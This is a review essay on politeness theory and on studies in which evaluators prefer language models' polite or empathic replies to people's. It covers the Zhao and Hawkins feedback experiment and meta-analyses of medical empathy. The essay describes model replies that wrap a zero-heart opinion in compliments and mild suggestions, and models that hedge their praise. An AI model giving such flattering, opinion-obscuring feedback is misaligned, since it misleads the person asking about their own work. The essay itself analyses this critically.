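# Why human evaluators may prefer language models' polite responses, and what preference studies can and cannot show

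## What is politeness, and how do researchers measure which response people prefer?

Linguists study politeness as the use of language to manage relations between people while also telling them things. A teacher who calls a weak poem "promising" gives up some accuracy and spares the poet some embarrassment. Researchers now also study politeness in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Evaluators, who may be judging responses meant for someone else, often choose a model's polite response over a person's when they do not know which is which. The meaning of that preference depends on what politeness consists of and how researchers turn individual choices into a percentage.

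### Face and the four groups of strategies

Most research on politeness starts from a theory by the linguists Brown and Levinson (*Politeness*, 1987), which is based on the idea of face. They took the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used "face" to mean the public self-image that a person claims. Brown and Levinson distinguished positive face, the wish for other people's approval, from negative face, the wish for freedom from imposition (Dimitrova-Galaczi, *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*). Ordinary remarks often threaten face. A request for help threatens negative face because it makes a claim on the hearer's time, and a criticism threatens positive face because it withholds approval.

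A speaker who has something threatening to say can stay silent or say it using strategies from four groups, illustrated here with feedback on a bad poem.

| Group | What the wording does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on-record | States the criticism with no softening | "The poem is bad." |
| Positive politeness | Builds rapport with compliments, interest or optimism | "You've got a good ear! This one doesn't work, but the next one will." |
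| Negative politeness | Reduces the imposition with hedges, apologies or indirectness | "Sorry, I may be missing something, but I'm not sure the poem quite works." |
| Off-record | Hints, so that the speaker could deny having criticised anything | "Poems are so hard to get right." |

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "I'm not sure" or "quite", that weakens a statement, either because the speaker is unsure or because they want to sound less harsh. The labels "positive" and "negative" politeness do not mean good and bad, as Lancaster University points out in its material on impoliteness, so negative politeness is not rudeness.

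Brown and Levinson rank the strategies from most to least threatening to the hearer's face: bald criticism, positive politeness, negative politeness and hints. They consider negative politeness safer than positive because a friendly compliment presumes a closeness that the hearer may not feel. They predict how much softening a remark needs by adding up the social distance between the two people, the power of one over the other, and the size of the imposition. A speaker should pick a safer strategy when the total is larger.

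Researchers who study Japanese, Chinese and Igbo have objected that this makes politeness too much a matter of individual calculation. Dimitrova-Galaczi reports that even "Today is Saturday" requires a Japanese speaker to choose among verb forms that mark the relationship between speaker and hearer, so nobody can say it neutrally. The objection applies less to experiments with English feedback, where speakers can choose their wording freely, but it is a reason not to assume without testing that the results hold in other languages.

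A second difficulty, in English as well, is that counting hedges shows what is in a text but not how anyone took it. Brown (2017), in *Politeness and impoliteness*, reviews forty years of research and describes a move towards studying politeness as something people negotiate in a particular setting. The Lancaster material warns analysts against simply counting strategies because name-calling between friends, for example, may be banter.

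### A model of the polite speaker

Brown and Levinson's theory sorts wordings into groups but does not precisely predict which one a speaker will use. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) built a mathematical model that does, and tested it on 202 people in the United States.

Each participant read twelve short scenarios. In one, Bob has recited a poem without knowing how good it was, and he asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems. The scenario showed Ann's true opinion as a number of hearts from zero to three. It also gave her a goal: to give accurate and informative feedback, to make Bob feel good, or to do both. Participants then picked what Ann would most likely say, using two menus. One offered "It was" and "It wasn't", the other "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing", which makes eight possible answers. (These are the scenarios that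 Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, later gave to language models.)

In the model, Ann gives each possible answer *w* a total utility, given her true opinion *s*:

U_total = ω_inf · U_inf(w; s) + ω_soc · U_soc(w) + ω_pres · U_pres(w; φ) − C(w)

The terms are as follows.

- U_inf is informational utility, ln P(s | w): the natural logarithm of the probability that Bob, having heard the answer, assigns to Ann's true opinion. It is zero if he is certain of the truth and falls further below zero the more the answer misleads him.
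- U_soc is social utility, the average number of hearts Bob will think he earned.
- U_pres is presentational utility, ln P(φ | w). The number φ stands for the mix of motives Ann wants Bob to see in her, from pure kindness at 0 to pure informativeness at 1. The term is high when the answer leads Bob to infer that mix.
- C(w) is a cost for length, so "wasn't terrible" costs a little more than "was terrible".
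- The three ω values are weights, which express how much Ann cares about each goal.

The probability that Ann gives an answer is proportional to exp(α · U_total), so she does not always pick the answer with the highest total. A larger α means that she picks it more consistently.

A stripped-down case, with only the first two goals, shows how the weights work. The word meanings come from *Social reasoning about social reasoning*, a textbook chapter on earlier versions of the model, which gives measured values on a scale of one to five hearts. Suppose that Ann thinks the poem deserves two hearts, that Bob takes her words literally, and that he considers all five ratings equally likely beforehand. The measured fit of "terrible" to two hearts is 0.52, and its fit to all five ratings adds up to 1.61, so on hearing it Bob gives the true rating a probability of 0.52/1.61, or 0.32. For "not terrible"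 the same division is 0.44/3.27, or 0.13. Leaving out the cost of the extra word, and calling the weight on kindness *k* and the weight on information 1 − *k*, the totals come out like this:

| Answer | U_inf | U_soc | Total at k = 0.1 | Total at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | −1.13 | 1.54 | −0.86 | 0.21 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | −2.01 | 3.68 | −1.44 | 0.83 |

With little weight on kindness, the blunt answer wins. The softer one overtakes it once *k* passes about 0.29.

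For the worst possible poem, worth one heart, the same calculation doesn't match what people say. "Wasn't terrible" beats "was terrible" only when *k* exceeds 0.64, because the phrase is close to false for such a poem. But "It was amazing" already beats "wasn't terrible" from about 0.55 upwards. A speaker with only these two goals would therefore never choose "wasn't terrible" for the worst poem, yet people do say it. Participants chose more negated answers for bad performances when Ann wanted to be both informative and kind than when she had either goal alone.

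Yoon and colleagues explain this with the third goal. A speaker who cannot be both honest and kind can still show that she cares about both by using a vague phrase such as "wasn't terrible". The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in participants' answers, but a version without the social term reached 96%, so that figure hardly separates them. A stricter comparison, which penalises a model for flexibility, favoured the full version over its nearest rival by a factor of at least 50,000. More surprisingly, when Ann's goal was to be both honest and kind, presentation had the largest fitted weight (0.54, against 0.36 for information and 0.11 for making Bob feel good). Even when her only stated goal was kindness, presentation (0.44) outweighed kindness (0.31).

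The explanation is somewhat fragile because it depends on how word meanings are estimated. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* estimates them jointly with the weights, a method that never treats a meaning as exactly zero. A code reconstruction of the model instead used the raw judgements of the 49 people who had rated the words' meanings, and the preference for "wasn't terrible" under both goals did not appear. All 49 had accepted "terrible" for a zero-heart performance, which gave "not terrible" a probability of zero there, and zero has no logarithm. The model also leaves out habit. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* describes a rival model that combines the speaker's own calculation with what the surrounding community usually says.

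A more basic limit for studying preferences is that participants predicted what Ann would say, but nobody asked them which answer was better or which one Bob would rather hear.

### Ratings, choices and win rates

Researchers can ask evaluators to rate each response on a scale, say from 1 to 7 for kindness. Ratings can show that both responses are good or that both are poor. But people use scales differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 6, and scores tend to cluster near the top.

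The alternative is a forced choice, in which the evaluator sees two responses and must pick one. This removes differences in how people use numerical scales, but it doesn't record how strong a preference is, so a slight leaning and a strong conviction both count as one vote. Some people also favour whichever response they read first. Zhao and Hawkins dealt with this by showing the two responses in random order, as described in *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, a shorter account of their experiment.

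A source's win rate is the share of comparisons in which evaluators choose its response. In a forced choice between two responses, choosing at random would produce a win rate of 50%. Zhao and Hawkins found that the models' responses had a win rate of 66% against people's.

Statisticians usually convert a win rate *p* into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A win rate of 50% gives zero, 66% gives about 0.66 (the match is a coincidence), and the losing side's 34% gives about −0.66. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5, which fits the intuition that near-unanimity is much harder to reach than a modest lead.

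With more than two competitors, researchers need a way to combine many pairings. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor *i* a single score β_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(β_i) / (exp(β_i) + exp(β_j))

Equivalently, the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two scores. Suppose responses from A beat those from B 66% of the time, and B's beat C's 66% of the time. A 66% win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.66, so A should lead C by about 1.33. The formula then predicts that A wins 79% of comparisons with C, even if nobody has compared them directly. This prediction holds only if a single scale can describe what evaluators want. If some evaluators prize warmth and others brevity, a single score per competitor averages their different preferences together.

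When Ann has two answers to choose from, Yoon and colleagues' rule for her choices has exactly this form, with α times the utility as the score. At equal weights in the example above, "wasn't terrible" leads by 0.62 in utility. Ann says it 65% of the time if α is 1 and 92% of the time if α is 4. A lopsided win rate can therefore come from a large difference between two responses, or from a small one that people notice consistently.

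Developers use such choices to rank and train language models. They rank models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to large numbers of votes. To train a model, they first fit a second program to predict which of two responses people will choose, then adjust the model so that its responses score highly with that program. Whatever sways evaluators, good or bad, can therefore affect how later models write.

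### Confounds and mediators

A win rate does not show why people preferred a response. Suppose evaluators prefer a model's feedback on the poem to a person's, and the model's feedback is longer. The extra words may be padding that evaluators take as a sign of effort. Length is then a confound, which is a difference between the responses, other than the one being studied, that could produce the preference. Trimming the padding would make the comparison fairer.

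But perhaps the model's response is longer because it includes a sentence telling the poet which stanza to fix. Length is then a mediator, a feature through which a real difference in quality acts. Cutting the response to the length of the person's would remove that useful sentence, and the comparison would understate how good the response was. Researchers can also add length and formatting to a Bradley–Terry model, a method known as style control, but this has the same problem because it adjusts for length whether the extra words are padding or advice. To separate the two, researchers have to vary one without the other, for instance by padding a response without adding advice.

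Politeness is hard to study on its own because, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, differences in wording usually come with differences in content. To separate the two, they took remarks from a game of hidden roles played by language models (DeepSeek's deepseek-chat) and had each remark rewritten in all four of Brown and Levinson's groups. Each rewrite was meant to keep the remark's meaning. Two researchers then checked the rewrites without knowing which strategy each was meant to show. Both judged the meaning intact in 92% of the rewrites with negative politeness and 85% of those with positive politeness, but in only one of the thirteen hints. The two often disagreed about meaning, so the percentages are rough. The poor result for hints probably isn't due to the method, though, since a hint works by leaving out part of the message.

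## What did the central experiment on polite feedback find?

Zhao and Hawkins ran two experiments with the scenarios that Yoon and colleagues used to test their model of the polite speaker. In one, language models chose from the same eight phrases that people were given in the original study. In the other, people and models each wrote a reply in their own words, and a separate group of people chose between the replies. The 66% win rate comes from this writing experiment. Two 2025 conference papers report the work: *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, written for cognitive scientists, and the longer *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, which adds an analysis of the wording.

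### Choosing from eight phrases

Zhao and Hawkins added a "default" condition, in which the speaker has no stated goal, to Yoon and colleagues' three goals. Combining these four conditions with thirteen short stories and four ratings produced 208 scenarios. They collected 30 answers per scenario from each of eleven models and compared how often models and people gave each phrase. Their main measure was the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sources rank the options in the same order of popularity and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

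GPT-4o matched people best, scoring 0.75. Five open models with 70 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored between 0.65 and 0.73. Two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored only 0.11 and 0.17, and often failed to do the task at all. Size probably doesn't fully explain the differences, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model at the time, scored only 0.41.

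The better models reproduced the main finding about people. When the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind about a performance worth zero hearts, Llama 3.3 70B favoured "It wasn't terrible" over "It was bad", as people did. But the models' answers varied less than people's, and a model usually gave the same answer to a scenario all 30 times. Describing the speaker in more detail, for instance as a man from Boston with 19 years' experience as a teacher, made no real difference.

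According to Zhao and Hawkins, the models did worst when the speaker's only goal was to inform. People often chose "It was bad" for a poor performance, while models sometimes used softer wording. But the evidence that the models did worst with this goal depends on the measure. By Pearson correlation, which compares how often each phrase was chosen, eight of the nine mid-sized and large models match people less well when the goal is to inform than when it is to be kind. By Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the phrases, eight of the nine do better when the goal is to inform. The models seem to rank the phrases in roughly the right order but misjudge how strongly people favour the most popular ones.

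The match also depends somewhat on the rating scale. In their shorter paper, Zhao and Hawkins report that the correlation for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.69 to 0.59 when they replaced a scale of one to five hearts with one of zero to three. People's answers stayed stable across the two scales.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the same multiple-choice task for somewhat newer ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. Murthy and colleagues fitted Yoon and colleagues' equation to the answers to estimate φ, the mix of motives that a speaker wants to show, which is higher for a more informative speaker. With no goal stated, φ was about 0.2 higher for models that reason before answering than for models that answer straight away.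 Telling a model to inform or to be kind also changed its answers more than the same goal changes people's. Newer models may therefore be more direct by default and may follow a stated goal more rigidly. But Murthy and colleagues collected no free replies and no human preferences, so their results don't show whether evaluators would still favour such models.

### How the writing experiment worked

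For the writing experiment, Zhao and Hawkins kept the 208 scenarios and removed the menu of phrases. They recruited 156 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them $15 an hour. Each person read four of the scenarios, mixed with four fillers about topics such as video games, and typed what the speaker would be most likely to say. This produced 624 replies, three for each scenario.

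GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B answered the same scenarios. Zhao and Hawkins instructed them to write a complete sentence, keep it "as short and concise as possible" and add nothing else, because they wanted the models' replies to be about as long as people's. They also set the models' temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero, so each model gave roughly its most probable reply.

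The appendix of the longer paper makes clear that each of the three models wrote one reply per scenario, for a total of 624, the same number as people wrote. The main text mentions "three responses from LLMs", which could be misread as three from each model. Zhao's master's thesis of August 2026, a later account of Zhao and Hawkins' experiments with the same three models, also gives a total of 624.

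Zhao and Hawkins also tried an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but left it out because it wrote overlong or unfinished replies, invented ratings and in extreme cases trailed off into random letters. The 66% figure therefore comes from three 2024 models that the researchers picked because they could do the task.

Another 156 people then acted as evaluators. Each judged four scenarios, with the speaker's true rating and goal in view, and made five forced choices about each:

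- one between a person's reply and a model's;
- two between a reply written for the stated goal and a reply written for a different goal, once with both replies from people and once with both from the same model;
- two between a reply written for the true rating and a reply written for a different rating, again once for people and once for a model.

The evaluators made 3,120 choices altogether, and 624 of these set a person against a model.

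### The poem that earned no hearts

Both papers print sample replies to a scenario in which Jenny has written a poem and asks Karen, who knows a lot about poems, how it was. In one case Karen's true opinion is zero hearts, and she wants to be both informative and kind. One person wrote: "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." A model's reply began "I loved the effort you put into your poem" and added that there was "a lot of potential". It ended with the criticism that "the rhythm and flow could use some improvement".

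The papers don't say how evaluators voted on this pair, but it's easy to see the appeal of the model's reply. It praises Jenny's effort and gives her two things to work on, whereas the person's reply implies that she didn't try very hard. The model's reply also follows a pattern that Zhao and Hawkins call "COMPLIMENT but SUGGESTION", which they often saw in the models' replies to poor performances. None of the eight phrases in the multiple-choice task could express this pattern.

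But the model's reply badly misrepresents Karen's opinion. People usually say that something "could use some improvement" when they think it is decent. Zhao and Hawkins recognise this in their rules for labelling replies, which count "there is still room for improvement" as an understatement at zero hearts but not at two. They also print a model's reply for a two-heart poem, in a case where Karen only wants to inform. In it, Karen says that she liked most of the poem but that there is "definitely room for improvement in a few places". From the criticism alone, Jenny could hardly tell whether Karen had given her two hearts or none. The person's reply for zero hearts is no more honest, so evaluators choosing between it and the model's reply are comparing two replies that both hide Karen's opinion.

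The advice about rhythm and flow also wasn't based on a real poem. The scenario says only that Jenny wrote one, so the model had to invent its faults, as would a person who wanted to be specific. Evaluators could judge whether the advice sounded useful but not whether it was right. The experiment therefore tests how people and models phrase an opinion they were given, not whether they can form a sound opinion of a poem.

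The model's reply is also more than twice as long as the person's, at 26 words to 12. For the two-heart poem, the model wrote 15 words and the person 10. Two pairs can't establish a general difference, and neither paper gives average lengths, so it is unclear whether the instruction to be brief made the replies similar in length.

### What the evaluators chose

Zhao and Hawkins tested the models' 66% win rate with a regression that allows the preference for one source to vary across evaluators and items. A lead this large would be very unlikely if evaluators had no overall preference (p < 0.001).

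The models' lead was largest when the speaker's goal was to inform, where they won 72% of the time, and smallest when the scenario stated no goal, where they won 58.3%. The differences between goals were larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

Oddly, the models did best when kindness was not the aim, even though Zhao and Hawkins had found them too soft in that condition of the multiple-choice task. With more freedom, the models may have given more specific feedback. Or people may have taken the instruction to inform as permission to be harsh, and evaluators may have disliked the result. The published examples include "It was horrible, my eyes are bleeding" and "Please for gods sake improve on these areas". Zhao and Hawkins don't identify who wrote these, but they sound more like human writing than the output of 2024 models. If harshness is the explanation, the models' lead should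 be largest for poor performances, but neither paper breaks the head-to-head results down by rating.

The 58.3% from the condition without a goal matters as much as the average. That condition is probably the closest to ordinary use, because people who ask for an opinion on a poem rarely say how they want honesty balanced against kindness. It is also where the models had the smallest advantage.

The other four choices tested whether replies fitted the scenario. Evaluators usually picked the reply written for the right goal or rating, and did so more often when models had written both replies.

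| Evaluators picked the reply written for | When people wrote both | When a model wrote both |
|---|---|---|
| The stated goal | 65.9% | 75.0% |
| The true rating | 70.8% | 76.1% |

Evaluators told the right reply from the wrong one three times out of four. They could not have done this if the models had written the same pleasant reply for every scenario, so that cannot explain the models' success.

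The results for ratings also show that many evaluators took the rating into account, at least when the two replies expressed different opinions. An evaluator who ignored the rating and always picked the more flattering reply would be right only when the wrong reply came from a lower rating. If the wrong reply came from a higher rating equally often, she would be right about half the time, but the actual figures were 71% and 76%. When a person's reply and a model's expressed the same opinion, the rating was less helpful in choosing between them, and tone may have mattered more.

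The models' higher scores may partly reflect how Zhao and Hawkins collected the replies. Each pair of model replies came from one model at zero temperature, which keeps its style constant. The human replies came from 156 people with different habits, so feedback that one person meant to be informative might read like feedback that another meant to be kind.

### How the replies differed in wording

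Zhao and Hawkins then looked for features of the text that might explain the preference, starting with negation, which is central to Yoon and colleagues' theory. Of the 1,248 replies, 527 used the "was" or "wasn't" pattern from the multiple-choice task. Only 35 of these, under 3% of all replies, used a negation such as "wasn't terrible", mostly for performances worth zero or one heart. When they could choose their own words, people and models mostly found other ways to be polite.

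People and models differed more clearly in vocabulary. People used casual words such as "awesome" and "great" more often, while models used more formal ones such as "fabulous" and "excellent". Zhao and Hawkins measured these differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups use every word equally often and grows as their word use becomes more different. They also applied it to politeness strategies. The numbers in brackets are the average divergence after they randomly shuffled the replies between groups.

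| Comparison | Words | Politeness strategies |
|---|---|---|
| People's replies and models' replies | 0.175 (0.058) | 0.023 (0.006) |
| Preferred replies and rejected replies | 0.013 (0.009) | 0.008 (0.006) |

People and models clearly differed in both their words and their strategies. Preferred and rejected replies differed very little in their words, though by more than chance would produce, and they did not differ significantly in their strategies (p = 0.087).

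Zhao and Hawkins also trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into groups. The best one used a list of numbers summarising each reply's meaning. It distinguished people's replies from models' with about 83% accuracy, but preferred replies from rejected ones with only 54%, barely better than guessing. Zhao and Hawkins take this, along with the small differences in words and strategies, as a sign that evaluators responded to something beyond individual words or politeness strategies.

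The 54% is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a classifier could only recognise the source, with 83% accuracy, and always guessed that the model's reply had won. Models won 66% of their comparisons with people, so this method would be right about 61% of the time in those comparisons, which is better than the actual classifier did.

A likely reason is that the preferred and rejected groups came from all five kinds of choice, although the papers don't say so. In four of the five, both replies came from the same source, so recognising the source would not help identify the preferred reply. The text alone would not show which reply fitted the scenario either, because "It was amazing" is a good answer at three hearts and a bad one at zero. Mixing the choices would also shrink any difference in words or strategies between the two groups. If the choices were mixed, ordinary features of the wording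 could still explain why evaluators preferred models' replies to people's. Analysing only the 624 head-to-head choices would test this more directly.

### Hedged praise

People and models differed most clearly in how politely they described good performances. Both used more positive politeness as the rating rose. People also cut back on hedges and other negative politeness, because praise needs no softening, but models kept using them. The gap was most noticeable when a speaker who aimed to inform had given two or three hearts.

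This habit could cause misunderstandings. Zhao and Hawkins give the example of a model that calls an analysis "reasonably sound". A reader who assumes that people hedge for a reason will suspect a problem, but the model may phrase all its praise that way. They suggest that training models to avoid harm may have produced the habit, but they didn't test this.

The size of the difference depends on how the replies are labeled, and labeling them was difficult. Zhao and Hawkins had two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mark the strategies in each reply. The two models produced the same set of labels only 39.8% of the time, so the researchers checked every label by hand and corrected those they thought were wrong. Some of their rules make it hard to tell hedging from advice. For example, they always count "could" and "would" as negative politeness, and they put "There are a few places to improve"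 in the same group because it avoids mentioning the listener. A model that adds a suggestion to its praise will therefore tend to score higher on negative politeness, even if the praise is wholehearted. An informative speaker may be right to offer a suggestion when a performance is worth two hearts out of three.

Hints are even harder to label. Li and colleagues gave 135 of the labelled items to another model, which agreed with the researchers on 70% of them. It recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only one of the 14 hints. Li and colleagues attribute this to Zhao and Hawkins knowing the speaker's true opinion. "It was interesting" is a veiled criticism only to someone who knows that the speaker gave zero hearts. Jenny would not know that, so the labels for hints describe what the speaker was hiding better than what she would have understood.

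### Why might evaluators have preferred the models?

Zhao and Hawkins say their analyses don't explain the preference. In the shorter paper, they suggest that evaluators may like a more formal style, or longer replies than paid online workers can realistically be expected to write. The models did use more formal words, which fits the first explanation, but no one varied formality separately from everything else. The two printed examples fit the second explanation, but it remains untested without length figures for the whole set.

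The longer paper suggests that evaluators may not have paid enough attention to the ratings and goals, and picked whichever reply "sounds nicer". In the rating results, evaluators often rejected a reply that expressed the wrong opinion, which counts against a strong version of this explanation. It is more plausible that they chose the more pleasant reply when both roughly fit the scenario. That could even explain the 72% for informative replies, if the human replies in that condition were harsh. Evaluators would then have rewarded models for being kind when the goal was to be informative.

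Zhao and Hawkins also suggest that people may expect an AI system to keep a polite distance. This might explain why evaluators tolerated so much hedging, but only if they believed a machine had written the replies. The scenarios presented every reply as something one person would say to another, so the idea fits this experiment poorly.

The design has limits whichever explanation is right. The scenarios were in English, and about 85% of the human replies came from people in the United States. Each scenario consisted of one question and one answer, so Jenny could not ask Karen what she meant by "rhythm and flow".

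The evaluators were also judging feedback on someone else's work. Zhao and Hawkins think this may have understated the effects of politeness. A heavily hedged criticism such as "Your work is a bit lacking" might frustrate or threaten the person who did the work more than it bothers an onlooker, and that person might also value warmth more. The models' replies contained plenty of both hedging and compliments, so recipients might have liked them more or less than the evaluators did.

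## Does the preference recur in other tasks, and is the human comparison a fair one?

The 66% win rate comes from short remarks about invented poems and other performances. Studies of longer replies to people who are ill or upset usually find that evaluators prefer the models' replies too, at least when they aren't told who wrote each one.

Much of this work follows a 2023 study by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues. They took 195 medical questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians answer strangers for free, and had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answer the same questions. Three clinicians rated both sets of replies. They found 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathic, against 4.6% of the physicians', according to *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025).

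The result doesn't depend on those three clinicians. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, gave 65 of the questions to 1,454 adults in the United States. Each participant read one question and one reply, and imagined having asked the question. On a five-point scale for empathy, ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 and the physicians' 2.60. They also told participants, sometimes falsely, whether the reply came from a physician or AI, and ChatGPT's replies scored higher under either label.

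### What the two syntheses cover

Howcroft and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots with that of healthcare professionals. The chatbot had to be a language model rather than a scripted program, and the questions had to come from real patients or people seeking medical help. Of 987 search results, 15 studies qualified, and in 13 of them at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the professionals.

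They then combined the 13 studies that reported enough data, all of which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. This set differs from the earlier 13, since it includes a study in which the professionals did better. The average standardised difference was 0.87 in the chatbot's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20.

The individual results behind that average vary widely, from 0.99 in favour of dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of GPT-4 over the staff who answer patients' complaints, and chance explains very little of this spread. The measures were also crude. Fourteen of the 15 studies used untested measures of empathy, most often a single question. The other used an established ten-question scale, and GPT-3.5 beat neurologists by only 0.15 on it, the smallest lead for a chatbot in the combined analysis. One study can't show that better measurement shrinks the effect, but it is a reason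 to treat 0.87 with caution. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias serious in six studies and moderate in the other nine. None of the 15 studies included the patients who had asked the questions among its evaluators.

A second synthesis, *AI-Generated Empathy* by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), looks beyond medicine and reviews research on how people perceive empathy from models and from humans. A short companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, supplies the statistics. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* that all 19 effect sizes in the meta-analysis favoured the models, averaging 0.54.

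A score of 19 out of 19 is less decisive than it sounds, because one paper can contribute several effect sizes and the 19 results may not come from 19 independent teams. The meta-analysis covers "several recently-published papers and preprints", some of which may also appear in Howcroft and colleagues' review. The two averages are best read as overlapping summaries of a young literature in which most of the models date from 2023 and 2024.

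### What a difference of 0.54 or 0.87 means

A standardised difference is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

d = (average for models − average for people) / standard deviation

The 0.54 is a Hedges' g, the same quantity with a slight correction for small samples. Dividing by the spread lets researchers combine studies that used different scales, and it makes the number a measure of how far two groups of responses overlap. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the overlap is as follows.

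| | d = 0.54 | d = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| Area that the two curves share | 79% | 66% |
| Human responses that score below the average model response | 71% | 81% |
| Chance that a random model response outscores a random human one | 65% | 73% |

The bottom row comes from the formula Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Howcroft and colleagues give the same 73%, and put the gap at roughly two points on a ten-point scale. So even with the larger difference, the human's response scores higher in more than a quarter of random pairings.

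Applying the formula in reverse converts Zhao and Hawkins' 66% win rate to a difference of about 0.58, close to the average for empathic replies. The comparison is only rough. In a forced choice, the same evaluator judges both replies to the same scenario, so a given gap in quality should usually produce a higher win rate than it would between randomly paired ratings.

Published effect sizes are also calculated with different denominators. Ruben and colleagues report 0.56 for their replication, dividing by the spread of the differences between paired replies. Applying the formula above to their averages gives about 0.83. Howcroft and colleagues calculate 1.91 for the original study, so ordinary readers seem to have seen a gap less than half as large as the three clinicians did.

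### GPT-4 against crisis-line volunteers

Physicians replying on Reddit may not represent human empathy at its best. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) sought a stronger human comparison in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. They prepared ten first-person accounts, five of happy experiences and five of painful ones, and ran four experiments with 556 evaluators in the United States and Canada. Evaluators read each account with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4, rated both replies for compassion on a five-point scale, then chose the one that addressed the experience better.

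For the first two experiments, ten people recruited online each replied to all ten accounts. Seven graduate students and research assistants ranked the writers by how compassionate their replies were, and the researchers kept the top five. The researchers also generated five GPT-4 replies to each account and used them all, without selecting the best. GPT-4's replies still averaged 4.08 for compassion in the first experiment, which hid the authorship from everyone, while the selected writers' replies averaged 3.50. In the second, evaluators who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's reply 68% of the time.

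The third experiment replaced the selected writers with five volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, which train people to support callers in a crisis. GPT-4's win rate rose to 74% among evaluators who didn't know the source. Its lead in compassion was larger for painful experiences (0.71 points) than for happy ones (0.51). Labelling the replies by source reduced the preference for GPT-4 but didn't remove it.

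More surprisingly, when Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared the crisis volunteers directly with the selected amateurs, evaluators rated the amateurs' replies as no less compassionate and preferred neither group. The researchers suggest that time pressure and compassion fatigue may hold professionals back. But the volunteers wrote these replies for a study, not for callers in distress, so time pressure on the job can't be the direct cause. A simpler possible explanation is that they were trained for telephone calls, where a good listener leaves pauses, asks questions and adjusts to the answers. None of this is possible in a single written reply.

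Five people are also a small sample of crisis volunteers. The statistical tests account for variation among evaluators but not among volunteers, so the 74% is strong evidence about those particular replies and weaker evidence about trained responders in general.

### Where people did better

Both exceptions in Howcroft and colleagues' review come from dermatology. In one, physicians rated dermatologists' replies as more empathic than GPT-3.5's. Evaluators without medical training also rated the dermatologists higher, but the difference was not significant. In the other, researchers counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in chat transcripts from clinicians and from Med-PaLM 2, a Google model built to answer medical questions. The model had not been instructed to sound empathic. It expressed compassion more often than the clinicians did, but they used more of the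 three kinds of expression overall.

Another exception concerns accuracy rather than empathy. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions about medication that hospital staff had sent to an advice centre in Hannover, and compared the centre's answers with GPT-3.5's. Three evaluators with between one and 23 years of experience all rated the centre's information higher and preferred its answers. They also found factual errors more often in the chatbot's answers. The evaluators were co-authors of the study and recognised the chatbot's text almost every time, so the test, though meant to be blind, was not blind in practice. Still, factual errors in drug advice are a better reason for a preference than tone.

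The three studies share two features that probably matter more than dermatology. All used models from around 2023, and the human replies came from professionals doing their normal work, often with support that a forum volunteer lacks. The dermatologists who beat GPT-3.5 were writing to their own patients, whose records they had. At the advice centre, a senior physician had to approve each answer before it was sent.

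It is hard to tell whether the older models or the better-placed humans made the difference. The most useful evidence comes from the only other study in the review in which clinicians answered their own patients with access to the patients' records. GPT-4 scored higher than those clinicians, but by 0.48, little more than half the average difference. A stronger human baseline may therefore shrink the preference, and a better model may restore it, but two studies with different measures are only weak evidence for this.

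Evaluators still rate newer models' replies above those of physicians on forums. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), evaluators judged replies to health questions on ten qualities. Replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians drew more negative ratings than those from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on every quality except the use of references. This updates the 2023 finding, but the human replies still come from a forum, so the human side of the comparison is no stronger. The preference also appears outside English. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed clinicians who did not know the source rated a chatbot's psychological advice in Swedish as comparable to experts' or better. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (2026), a survey with many German-speaking participants,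 most people tended to rate models' replies as more empathic than the human one.

### Who wrote the human replies?

The writers labeled "human" in these studies differed widely in how much time they had, what they were paid, what depended on the result, how they were trained and how well they knew the person they were writing to.

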